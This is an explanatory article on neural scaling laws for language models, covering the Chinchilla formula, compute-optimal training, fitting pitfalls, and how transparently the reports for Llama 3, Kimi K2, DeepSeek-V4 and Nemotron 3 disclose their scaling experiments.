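# Transparency of scaling-law evidence in technical reports for large AI models

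## What a scaling law says and what evidence it rests on

For large language models, a scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, the amount of text it is trained on, or the computing power used to train it. Researchers train many small models, record the error of each, fit a curve to the results and extend it to sizes that nobody has trained yet. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that the error of language models fell along smooth curves, some spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Developers now routinely use such curves to plan expensive training runs.

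The public learns about these measurements mainly from technical reports, the long documents that AI companies release alongside new models. Some reports contain a fitted formula and a chart of the training runs used to fit it. Others list benchmark scores but don't explain how the company chose the model's size, so outsiders can check much more for some developers than for others.

### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

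A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that does. If the text is "She poured milk into her tea" and the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.5 after the first five words, its loss on that token is the natural logarithm of 1/0.5, or 0.69. If the probability were 0.01, the loss would be 4.6.

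Pretraining loss is the average of this quantity over a large body of text that the developer kept out of training, and lower is better. It describes a base model, which has been through pretraining, the long first stage of training on a large corpus, but not post-training, the later stages that turn it into a useful assistant. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss (Chang, *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, university lecture slides). A loss of 2 is a perplexity of 7.4, about the uncertainty of picking among seven equally likely tokens.

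Losses from different developers are rarely directly comparable. Kaplan and colleagues warn that the constants in their formulas depend on the vocabulary and on how the text is split into tokens. When Meta changed its tokenizer between two generations of Llama models, the average English token grew from 3.17 to 3.94 characters, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical report by Meta's Llama Team. A per-token loss covers more text with the new tokenizer than with the old one, so the two losses are in different units.

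Three quantities go into the formulas:

- **Parameters (N)** are the adjustable numbers in a model. Kaplan and colleagues leave out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens and their positions into vectors. Later work often counts them, which makes little difference for a large model and a noticeable one for a small model.
- **Tokens (D)** are the pieces of text that the model trains on, counted over the whole run.
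- **Training compute (C)** is the number of arithmetic operations in training, in FLOP (floating-point operations).

For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, C is about 6 × N × D. In the forward pass, which makes a prediction, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2N operations. The backward pass then works back through the layers to find how each parameter should change. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that this requires two calculations per layer, one for the layer's own weights and one for the error passed to the layer before it, and that each takes about as many operations as the forward pass. This adds 4N, for a total of 6N per token.

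The shortcut leaves out some operations, such as the part of the attention mechanism whose computation grows with the length of the text, but it is still a good approximation. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, counted the operations one by one for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals were between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND.

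### The loss formula

That 2022 paper came from the AI company DeepMind, and researchers usually call it the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced. Most later work starts from its formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss. The other five letters are constants, which researchers find by fitting the formula to real runs.

E is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain for a perfect predictor with unlimited data. After "She poured milk into her", the words "coffee" and "bowl" are both reasonable, and no model can reliably predict which one the writer chose. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) expresses this as an identity in which expected loss equals the entropy of the language plus an excess that depends on the model. The loss alone doesn't show how large each part is, so E has to be estimated by fitting it together with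 the scaling law's other parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, but a different fit gives a different value.

A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model. With the fitted values A = 406.4 and α = 0.34, doubling the number of parameters N shrinks this term by 21%. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. With B = 410.7 and β = 0.28, doubling the number of tokens D shrinks it by 18%. There is some theoretical reason to expect terms of this form, with exponents around one half in simple cases. Both fitted exponents are lower, and all four constants are empirical estimates.

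DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or 1.99. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or 1.94. Chinchilla's smaller size raises the second term by 0.031, but its larger dataset lowers the third by 0.088, with roughly the same training compute.

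A division between parameters and tokens is compute-optimal when it gives the lowest loss for a fixed compute budget. To find it, fix C and substitute D = C/(6N) into the formula, which leaves N as the only unknown. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, a 1% increase in parameters and a 1% increase in tokens would reduce the loss by the same amount. Putting D = C/(6N) back in and solving gives

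N_opt = G × (C/6)^a, with a = β/(α + β)

D_opt = (1/G) × (C/6)^b, with b = α/(α + β)

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β)). The exponents a and b add up to 1, because N and D have to multiply to C/6. They also cross over: the exponent on parameters has the data exponent β on top. If the size penalty falls quickly as models grow (a large α), a modest increase in size is enough to keep it in check, and most of any extra compute should go to tokens.

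With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, a is about 0.45 and b about 0.55, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters (D divided by N) rises by a factor of about 1.6 for each hundredfold increase in compute. If a and b were equal, the best model for a hundredfold larger budget would be ten times larger and trained on ten times as many tokens, and the ratio would stay the same at every scale. A rule of thumb such as "20 tokens per parameter" therefore depends on a and b being equal, or close to it.

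### Three ways of fitting the law

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from under 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and analysed them in three ways. Later papers still call these Approaches 1, 2 and 3.

In Approach 1, the researchers held model sizes fixed and varied the number of tokens. They trained each size, from 70 million parameters to about 10 billion, four times, with the longest run 16 times the length of the shortest. Each run produced a curve of loss falling with compute. At 1,500 levels of compute, the researchers found the run with the lowest loss, then fitted power laws to the model sizes and token counts of those runs.

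Approach 2, the parabola method, uses an isoFLOP sweep, which is a set of runs that share one compute budget but divide it differently between model size and training data. At 6 × 10^18 FLOP, a developer could train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, one with 200 million on 5 billion, or one with 1 billion on 1 billion. The smallest model in a sweep has too little capacity and the largest has too little data, so plotting loss against the logarithm of model size produces a U-shaped curve. A parabola fitted to the points gives the model size with the lowest loss. Hoffmann and colleagues did this at nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP, then fitted a power law to the nine minima to obtain a and b.

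Approach 3, the surface fit, uses the final losses from all these runs to estimate the five constants of the loss formula at once. A numerical optimiser searches for the values that bring the predicted losses closest to the observed ones, using an error measure that gives outliers little weight.

| Approach | a (parameters) | b (tokens) | Optimal tokens for 67 billion parameters | Optimal tokens for 1 trillion parameters |
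|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed sizes, varying tokens | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.5 trillion | 21.2 trillion |
| 2. Parabola method | 0.49 | 0.51 | 1.7 trillion | 26.5 trillion |
| 3. Surface fit | 0.46 | 0.54 | 4.1 trillion | 94.1 trillion |

All three sets of exponents suggest growing models and data at nearly the same rate, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had put a at 0.73. The token counts agree much less well. For a trillion-parameter model, the surface fit implies more than three times as many training tokens as either of the other methods. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) traced this gap to an optimiser that had stopped too early.

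The parabola method has probably been the most widely used. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon among the method's users and attributes its appeal to simplicity, since it needs only quadratic and straight-line fits. A parabola fit finds the best division, but predicting the loss of a model well away from that division requires the full formula.

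All three approaches also depend on the learning-rate schedule, which the formula leaves out. The learning rate is the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and developers usually lower it on a schedule that runs to the planned end of training. Results from halfway through a long run are therefore a poor estimate of the results of a finished run half as long. Hoffmann and colleagues found clearly worse results when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the actual run, so they matched the schedule's length to the run's.

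### Two models worked through

For Gopher's compute budget, the fits put the best model somewhere between 40 and 70 billion parameters. DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla at the upper end of the range:

- tokens per parameter: 1.4 × 10^12 / (7 × 10^10) = 20
- training compute: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP

Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style test across 57 subjects, while Gopher, a model four times its size, scored 60.0%. This is good evidence that Gopher was too large for the compute used to train it. It is weaker evidence for the exact optimum, because Hoffmann and colleagues had only these two comparable runs at large scale. They also trained Chinchilla with a better optimiser, which lowers the loss by itself.

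The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

- tokens per parameter: 15.6 × 10^12 / (4.05 × 10^11) ≈ 39
- training compute: 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's researchers ran isoFLOP sweeps at budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP, used the parabola method, and extrapolated to 3.8 × 10^25. The predicted optimum was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, a ratio of about 41, so the model is close to the optimum for Meta's data and methods. The ratio of 20 comes from DeepMind's 2022 setup, and a reader who applied it here would wrongly conclude that Meta trained this model for about twice as long as it should have. Besiroglu and colleagues note that a study from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, found the best ratio to be sensitive to data quality, with better data favouring fewer tokens per parameter.

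### Training past the optimum

"Compute-optimal" refers only to training compute. EleutherAI's *transformer math*, a guide by an open research group, calls the 20-to-1 rule optimal "in one very specific sense" and advises most developers to ignore it. It recommends that they decide what running cost they can accept, then train the largest model that stays under it on as many tokens as they can.

A developer trains a model once but may run it for millions of users, and a model with N parameters uses about 2N operations for each token it processes. A smaller model therefore needs less computation per token. Within limits, it can also reach the same loss as a larger model if it trains on enough extra text.

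The loss formula gives a rough estimate of how much more training data a smaller model needs to match a larger one. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, a model half the size of Chinchilla, at 35 billion parameters, would need about 3.6 trillion tokens to match Chinchilla's predicted loss, or roughly 104 tokens per parameter. Training would take 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, 30% more than Chinchilla, but the model would use half as much compute per token once deployed. These savings would offset the extra training compute after the deployed model had processed about 2.5 trillion tokens, which a popular product could plausibly reach.

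*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) builds this trade-off into the scaling law. Once the number of tokens a model is expected to process in use approaches the number in its pretraining data, the cheapest way to reach a given quality shifts towards training a smaller model for longer. In the paper's experiments, quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. However, the usual fitting procedure overestimated the benefit of extra data in extremely long runs, which is a reason for caution with calculations like the one above.

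Within one family of models, Meta sized the 405-billion-parameter model near the compute optimum and trained the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models for much longer than is compute-optimal, because they then perform better than compute-optimal models that cost the same to run. If the smallest model was trained on the whole corpus of about 15 trillion tokens, its ratio was close to 1,900 tokens per parameter. According to Czech and colleagues, developers generally overtrain small and medium production models on purpose, while the largest model in a family is still often near the optimum. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise interprets ratios far above 20 as a choice made for cheap inference (running the finished model).

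This makes the ratio hard for outsiders to interpret. A developer that publishes N and D for a finished model reveals how it divided its compute budget. But outsiders cannot tell whether it followed its scaling law or departed from it for commercial reasons unless it also publishes its estimate of the optimum.

### Planning, forecasting and the need for the runs

Developers use scaling laws mainly to plan. A company can usually afford only one run at full size, so it uses small runs to choose the model's size, the mixture of its training data and often the architecture. Meta also used scaling laws to predict a benchmark score. It first related training compute to the loss on the correct answers of ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice test, and then related that loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve. The forecast extrapolated over four orders of magnitude of compute and was only slightly below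 the finished model's actual score.

The other use is forecasting by people who do not train the models. If loss falls predictably with compute, someone who can estimate next year's compute can estimate next year's loss, and perhaps infer something about capabilities. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, credits the laws with keeping progress predictable despite diminishing returns. Lu also argues that the "compute" in the formula is an abstraction that hides how efficiently a developer turns real hardware and methods into training, so a forecaster has to estimate that efficiency separately.

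Both uses are extrapolations, which an outsider is much less able to judge than the developer. The largest runs in Meta's sweep used 10^22 FLOP, and the model they were used to plan took 3,800 times as much. The effect of a small error in an exponent grows over such a range. Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs of a bend in their data. Lines through the smallest, middle and largest thirds of the points along their frontier had different slopes, which suggested that the best models at high budgets might be even smaller than their power law predicts. The published formula has no bend, so a reader who has only the formula cannot know that they saw signs of one.

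*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of the field, found that scaling-law studies differ in the equation they fit, the training setup and the optimisation method, and that each of these can change the law and the conclusions drawn from it. If other researchers have the N, D and final loss of each run, they can try a different equation, drop suspicious points, or compute the exponents' uncertainty. Besiroglu and colleagues could show that the published Chinchilla surface fit was wrong only because they recovered about 240 of the runs from a figure.

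Even rounding an exponent can substantially change a scaling law's predictions. The text of *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the optimal number of tokens as 0.29 × C^0.53. For 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, that formula yields about 10.5 trillion tokens, more than a third below the 16.55 trillion that Meta derived from the same fit. Most of the difference comes from rounding the exponent to two decimal places. Czech and colleagues extracted the data points from Meta's chart, repeated the parabola method and obtained an exponent of 0.537, with which the formula gives 15.8 trillion tokens.

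## Deciding what a report must contain for its scaling law to be checkable

A scaling law is checkable if an outsider could use the published material to discover that the law was wrong. That material must therefore give the parameters, tokens and final loss of every run used in the fit, explain how the developer counted or measured each of them, and list any runs left out. Without the definitions and exclusions, a refit may disagree with the original even if the law is correct.

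### What scaling-law papers leave out

*(Mis)Fitting*, a survey by Li and colleagues, covers 51 papers, mostly on language models but also on vision, speech, translation and game-playing systems. They give no rule for how they chose the papers, so their counts may not hold for the whole field.

| Detail | Papers that provide it | Share of the 51 without it |
|---|---|---|
| A quantified scaling law | 45 | 12% |
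| Description of the training setup | 40 | 22% |
| Definition of the equation's variables | 36 | 29% |
| Description of the evaluation | 29 | 43% |
| Description of the curve fitting | 28 | 45% |
| Analysis code | 19 | 63% |
| Metric scores or checkpoints | 17 | 67% |

Six papers had no fitted law, so they had no curve fitting to describe. At least 17 of the other 45 (38%) did not describe theirs. The omission in the last row is the most serious for an outsider, because two thirds of the papers provided neither the measured results nor the models needed to measure them again. The survey lists no code, checkpoints or scores for the Kaplan and Chinchilla papers, DeepSeek's first language-model report or the Llama 3 report.

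The evidence was also often limited. Among papers that stated how many data points they used for each law, most used fewer than 50, and some used as few as four. Only 13 of the 51 papers trained any model above 2 billion parameters, and most did not meaningfully validate their law.

### How much the fitting choices matter

Li and colleagues also fitted their own scaling laws, changing one choice at a time. They used three sources of data: the 245 Chinchilla runs that Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered, a public set of models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, and their own models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters.

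The fitted optimum depended heavily on the range of tokens-per-parameter ratios in the runs. At budgets above 10^22 FLOP, it was below 18 when the fit included only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, and above 22 when it included only runs with at least 22. A developer that trains only near its preferred ratio may therefore find that ratio confirmed whether or not it is the best one.

The result also depended on the optimiser's starting constants. Starting from the published Chinchilla constants gave nearly the same law as the published one, even though a search from 4,500 starting points found constants that fitted the same data better. A replication that starts from the published constants is therefore weak confirmation of them.

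Changing the error measure affected the results less, although the recommended token counts still varied widely. These experiments probably overstate the problem for a developer with a large sweep. The survey's own 1-billion-parameter model was trained for only one length, about 21 billion tokens, or roughly 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. Its charts extend the fitted laws to Llama 3's budget, about 300,000 times as much.

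There is a mathematical reason why the spread of ratios matters, which Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, work out in detail. Suppose that every run uses 20 tokens per parameter and that both exponents are 0.4. Then D is always 20N, and the loss formula reduces to

L = E + (A + 0.30 × B)/N^0.4

The runs can determine the sum in brackets but not A and B separately. The sum is about 900 with A = 300 and B = 2,000, and also with A = 600 and B = 1,000. Both pairs fit every run equally well, but the compute-optimal ratio is about 115 tokens per parameter for the first pair and about 3.6 for the second. Real exponents are rarely exactly equal, but they are often close enough for small errors in the measured losses to hide the difference.

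Kricheli and colleagues turned this into a test that needs only the list of ratios and a rough value for the data exponent. Of 206 candidate papers, they found 24 that fitted a law in both N and D and whose ratios they could recover. Eleven passed and 13 failed, including three that used a single ratio. The Chinchilla runs, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, passed comfortably. Most of the failures were mild, meaning the runs separate the effects of size and data poorly but the fit may still be usable. In their own experiments, varied designs predicted held-out losses better in 97.3% of comparisons, though the models had at most 77 million parameters.

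### The checklist

The survey ends with a checklist for authors, which also works as a list of questions for readers:

- Hypothesis: what is the equation, which variables and constants does it contain, and what does it assume about how they interact?
- Training setup: how many models did the developer train, at which sizes, on how much data, and with any repeated text? How did it count parameters, tokens and compute? How did it choose the learning rate and other settings, and did they change with scale?
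- Data collection: which checkpoints did it evaluate, on what text and with what metric? Did it smooth or interpolate the results?
- Fitting: which error measure, algorithm and starting values did it use? Did it drop any points, and how did it validate the law?

Li and colleagues don't rank these questions, but some gaps are much easier to repair than others. A missing description of the fitting does limited harm if the runs are public, because an outsider can try several optimisers and error measures in an afternoon. Without the runs, even a perfect description of the optimiser is almost useless.

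### What each level of disclosure permits

The least informative disclosure is a claim that performance scaled as expected. If the developer has released several model sizes, outsiders can test whether the larger ones do better, but not whether the developer predicted the result in advance, or how accurately.

If a report gives both the fitted exponents and the coefficients, a reader can calculate the model size that the law recommends for a given compute budget and compare it with the model that the developer built. The reader still cannot check how well the formula fits the runs or whether the stated uncertainty is right. For example, Hoffmann and colleagues reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent a in their surface fit. This range is far too narrow, but a reader could not tell that from the formula alone.

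A chart without axis values lets outsiders count the points and test whether the largest model lies on the curve through the smaller ones. They cannot calculate an exponent from it, because the slope depends on the scales of both axes. A formula is more useful for finding the exponent, so this ordering of disclosures is only approximate.

Once the axes have values, outsiders can measure the points and test whether the published law fits them. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, decoded 115 runs from a Chinchilla chart whose file stores the coordinates of every point. Their refit gave an interval about 0.045 wide for *a*, more than forty times the published width and close to what Besiroglu and colleagues had found from a different chart. Czech and colleagues used a chart of the same kind from the Llama 3 report.

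A chart's design limits how precisely outsiders can recover its data. Besiroglu and colleagues had to read losses from a scale of 256 colours, which is accurate to about 0.01. Sun and Xiao could read them from an axis, and their method typically recovers three to four significant figures. Outsiders cannot test whether the developer left some runs off a chart, however good it is.

A table of every run removes the measurement error and can include more columns. The Chinchilla paper has a partial one, with the layers, widths and other dimensions of 50 models but not their losses. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, used it to recompute the parameter counts and found that the reported counts differed from a standard formula's results for all 50 models, by up to 15.2%. The discrepancy mattered little, since the best ratio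 stayed near 20 tokens per parameter under each of the three interpretations they tried. With a complete table, an outsider could also drop any run and see whether the exponents changed, but would still have to trust the reported losses.

With checkpoints and code, outsiders can measure those losses again, including on different text. Kricheli and colleagues released about 1,900 models with their training metrics and code. Checkpoints from partway through training may also improve the fit. *A Hitchhiker’s Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* assembled losses for 485 published models, fitted more than 1,000 laws to them, and found that including these intermediate checkpoints made predictions more accurate. Li and colleagues found the benefit unreliable, perhaps partly because the learning rate has not yet come down at those points. Even with a full release, outsiders cannot test whether the law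 holds for a model so large that only the developer can afford to train it.

### Details that can decide a check

**Counting parameters.** The smallest Chinchilla model has a vocabulary of 32,168 tokens and a width of 512, so its embedding table has about 16 million parameters, more than a third of the total. In the largest model in the same table, the embeddings are about 1% of 16 billion parameters. Leaving embeddings out of the count therefore changes the slope of the fitted curve. Schaeffer and colleagues tested a simplified version of this by shifting every model's count by the same constant, up to 40 million parameters in either direction. Across that range, the fitted α went from 0.20 to 0.48. Multiplying every count by the same factor left the exponent almost unchanged, because the coefficient A absorbed the change. Differences in counting also explain part of the disagreement between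 the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws.

For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its parameters for each token, a report must give both the total and the active parameter counts. A model with 100 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, trained on 1 trillion tokens has 10 training tokens per total parameter but 100 per active parameter. Using the total count as N in 6ND would also overstate the training compute tenfold.

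Li and colleagues saw no visible change in their fits when they replaced a detailed FLOP count with the approximation 6ND, but they warn that the approximation may fail for models trained on very long contexts.

In the survey's experiments, the best peak learning rate was 0.004 for models with 12 million parameters and 0.001 for those with 1 billion. Using one rate for all sizes makes models at one end of the range perform worse than they could, which can look like an effect of size. The choice of learning rate greatly changed the fitted laws. Tuning the rate separately for each run made the fit less stable, possibly because the grid of rates was too coarse, so Li and colleagues recommend a fixed rate or a fixed formula for setting it. A report should therefore state how the developer set the learning rate and whether each run's schedule ended when the run did.

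For its scaling law to be checkable, a report must identify the tokenizer and the evaluation text. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) found that the best ratio of training bytes to parameters stays nearly constant when the tokenizer changes, so a developer that borrows a recipe should match bytes per parameter instead of tokens per parameter. For example, 20 tokens of English text per parameter under Meta's old tokenizer would correspond to about 16 under its new one. Li and colleagues found that neither loss predictions nor optimal ratios carry over from one evaluation set to another, even for the same models.

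**Excluded runs.** Researchers often have good reasons to drop runs, and readers can judge an exclusion when they have the results both with and without those runs. Besiroglu and colleagues left five of the 245 recovered points out of their main estimates. These runs had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and some had losses up to 70% higher than models with similar compute. They also reported the comparison with all five included, and the published law still fitted poorly. In the survey's experiments, by contrast, removing the largest models shifted the predicted optimum considerably.

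The Chinchilla paper rounds the exponent β to 0.28, but Besiroglu and colleagues found the value 0.2849 in comments in its source files. At 10^11 tokens, the rounded exponent makes the data term about 13% too large. This adds 0.04 to the predicted loss, most of the gap the formula predicts between Gopher and Chinchilla. At this scale, rounding an exponent can change its term by up to 13% at two decimal places, about 1.3% at three, and about 0.1% at four, and developers can report four places with no extra effort.

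### Measurements and the questions they answer

| Measurement | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| N, D and final loss of every run | Does the formula fit, and how uncertain are its exponents? |
| Range of tokens-per-parameter ratios | Could these runs have revealed a different optimum? |
| Layers, widths, vocabulary size, and total and active parameters | What does N mean in this formula? |
| Method of counting FLOP, and context length | Do the runs in a sweep really share one budget? |
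| Learning rate and schedule length for each run | Did every model size get a fair chance? |
| Bytes per token, and the evaluation text | Can the losses and ratios be compared with another developer's? |
| Excluded runs, with results both ways | Does the conclusion depend on the selection? |
| Coefficients to four decimal places | What does the law predict at the target budget? |
| Predicted and actual loss of the largest model | Did the extrapolation hold? |

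## Reading reports that publish scaling experiments

Meta and Moonshot AI have both published scaling experiments for their large models, mainly as charts. The charts show that the experiments took place and give their approximate results, but readers who want the numbers have to reconstruct them from the charts. Most other developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, publish much more about the finished model than about the small training runs that led to it.

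### Two reports from 2024

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (July 2024) is unusually informative. It contains the isoFLOP sweep, a chart of the best token count at each budget, the fitted formula, and the model that the formula predicted would be best. Meta's researchers also describe how they trained the small models, which had between 40 million and 16 billion parameters, with a subset of the sizes used at each budget. The learning rate rose for the first 2,000 steps, then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak, which was between 0.0002 and 0.0004 depending on model size. The batch size (how much text the model processes between updates) was fixed at each budget and ranged from 250,000 to 4 million across budgets.

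Meta does not give the rule it used to set the learning rate for each model size. The peak rates differ by a factor of two across models that differ in size by a factor of 400. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the best rate fell by a factor of four between 12 million and 1 billion parameters. Their setup was different, so their rates don't transfer directly. But if Meta trained its smallest models at too low a rate, their losses were too high and the fitted optimum is wrong. The report has no results at other learning rates, which would settle the question.

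Meta's recommended model, with 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, would need 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP by the 6ND approximation, 5% more than the stated budget of 3.8 × 10^25. The model Meta trained fits the budget almost exactly. Meta may have counted compute or parameters differently in the sweep, but it does not explain either count in its section on scaling laws.

The discrepancy probably had little effect on the result. Meta's researchers observed that the isoFLOP curves become flatter around the minimum as the budget grows, so a small departure from the best split between model size and training tokens has little effect on the loss. They cited this as their reason for choosing 405 billion parameters. The more serious omissions are the uncertainty of the exponent, any runs left out of the fit, and a predicted loss for the flagship model. Without that prediction, readers can compare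 the recommended model size with the chosen one, but cannot check whether the sweep predicted the loss correctly.

Meta also used scaling experiments to choose its training data. It trained several small models on each candidate mixture and used them to predict how a large model would perform on that mixture. The researchers then trained a larger model on the best candidate and tested it on benchmarks. The final mixture was about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. The report omits results for the rejected mixtures, so a reader cannot see how much the optimal model size would have changed with different data.

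*DeepSeek LLM*, DeepSeek's first language-model report, also dates from 2024 and bears directly on that question. It is the source of the finding, noted by Besiroglu and colleagues, that better data favour fewer training tokens per parameter.

This limits what anyone can conclude from a published exponent. A developer that improves its data filtering after a sweep may need to repeat the sweep, because it measured scaling on data filtered the old way. When an outsider compares two developers' ratios, the lower one could result from better data, a different tokenizer or a different way of counting parameters. The outsider would need data from the individual runs to separate these explanations.

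### Kimi K2's sparsity law

Llama 3 is a dense model, but most large open-weight models released since then are mixture-of-experts models. Some of their layers contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The developer therefore has to choose the number of experts as well as the model size and the amount of data.

*Kimi K2* (2025), a report by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, contains an experiment on sparsity, which Moonshot defines as the total number of experts divided by the number of active ones. The Kimi K2 model sends each token to 8 of its 384 experts, so its sparsity is 48. It has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32.6 billion are active for each token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens.

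The researchers trained small models with 8 active experts and one shared expert that every token uses. They then varied the total number of experts to obtain sparsities of 8, 16, 32, 48 and 64. Since the number of active experts stayed the same, so did the computation per token, while the model's total size grew. Greater sparsity consistently lowered the loss. To reach a validation loss of 1.5, a model with sparsity 48 needed less compute than the less sparse models, by these factors:

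| Compared with | Factor by which sparsity 48 reduces compute |
|---|---|
| Sparsity 8 | 1.69 |
| Sparsity 16 | 1.39 |
| Sparsity 32 | 1.15 |

These three numbers also show how the benefit changes with each doubling of sparsity, which Moonshot does not state. Going from sparsity 8 to 16 reduces compute by a factor of 1.69/1.39, or 1.22, and going from 16 to 32 reduces it by 1.21. The step from 32 to 48 is less than a doubling, and its factor of 1.15 corresponds to about 1.27 per doubling. The benefit therefore does not appear to shrink within this range. If the trend continued, a sparsity of 64 would need roughly 8% less compute than 48. Moonshot plots a curve for 64 but chose 48 because greater sparsity makes the infrastructure more complex. The choice is therefore a compromise between loss and engineering complexity, not evidence that 48 gives the lowest loss.

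Moonshot calls this result a sparsity scaling law, but presents it as five curves without an equation. The compute axis is marked at 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP. Kimi K2 took about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train, by the 6ND approximation with active parameters, which is some 3,000 times the upper mark. Savings at a single loss value don't show whether the savings grow, shrink or stay the same over that range. The chart also doesn't show how each run divided its compute between parameters and tokens.

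A second chart in the report may be more useful to outsiders, although Moonshot included it for a different purpose. It compares models with different numbers of attention heads, the components that relate tokens to one another. At four compute budgets between 1.2 × 10^20 and 9 × 10^20 FLOP, doubling the number of heads lowered the loss by 0.5% to 1.2%. But with a context of 128,000 tokens, going from 64 heads to 128 would increase the computation needed to run the model by 83%, so Moonshot chose 64 for Kimi K2.

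The chart plots loss against training tokens at fixed compute budgets, as in an isoFLOP sweep. An outsider could read a run's token count from the axis and use it with the budget to calculate the number of active parameters. At 9 × 10^20 FLOP, for example, a run of 100 billion tokens implies about 1.5 billion active parameters. The lowest points on the curves would give a rough estimate of Moonshot's compute-optimal ratio for small models.

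Some research papers on mixture-of-experts models do publish an equation. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) starts from this one:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + j/((1 − S)^δ × N^γ) + e

Here N is the total number of parameters and S is the sparsity, which is 0 for a dense model. The first two terms and the constant e come from the Chinchilla formula. The third term depends only on sparsity, and the fourth allows the effect of sparsity to change with model size, a question that Moonshot's three ratios do not settle. Fitting the formula means estimating ten constants instead of five, which requires more runs and more variety among them. At each of five compute budgets, the optimal model under the fitted law has more total parameters and fewer active ones as sparsity increases.

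With an equation, readers can also test a law on runs that weren't used to fit it. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) fitted an earlier law of this kind and tested it on models with a sparsity of 0.98, where sparsity is one minus the fraction of experts that are active. The law explained 99% of the variation in loss among the runs used for the fit but only 68% among the held-out runs, where the mean squared error was about ten times higher. Kimi K2's sparsity is 1 − 8/384, or 0.979, so the law did worst at almost exactly the sparsity that Moonshot chose. This is a good reason to want the runs behind Moonshot's own curves, though it doesn't show that those curves are wrong.

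Reports define sparsity differently, which can easily mislead readers. Moonshot's 48 and the 0.979 above describe the same model, and *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* uses a third definition. A sparsity value is hard to interpret unless the report also states the number of experts, as Moonshot does.

### Open-weight reports of 2025 and 2026

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, Pro and Flash. DeepSeek gives their total and active parameter counts and the number of training tokens, and has released checkpoints. The chapter on pretraining has headings for data construction, model and training setups, training instability and evaluation, but none for scaling laws. Flash does worse on tests of knowledge, which DeepSeek attributes to its smaller size. The two models give a reader only two data points, too few to determine the five constants of the Chinchilla formula or the ten of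 the formula with sparsity.

The chipmaker Nvidia gives much more detail about its finished models. For the model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the learning rate rose to 0.001 over the first 8.4 billion tokens, stayed there for 80% of the run, and fell to 0.00001 over the last 5 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) gives the same kind of schedule for a larger model, with a peak rate of 0.00025. Nvidia took most of the other settings from an intermediate model, Nemotron 3 Super, so a reader also needs that model's report. These settings are all on the checklist by Li and colleagues, but Nvidia doesn't include the sweep that would show how loss depends on size and data.

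Nvidia did publish one careful set of loss measurements. It trained Ultra mostly in a four-bit number format, which saves computation but reduces precision. To measure the effect on training loss, the researchers took checkpoints at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched them to a 16-bit format and continued training for 74 billion tokens. The average difference in loss stayed below 0.4%. This is good evidence about the number format but not about scaling with size, because every measurement compares two versions of the same model.

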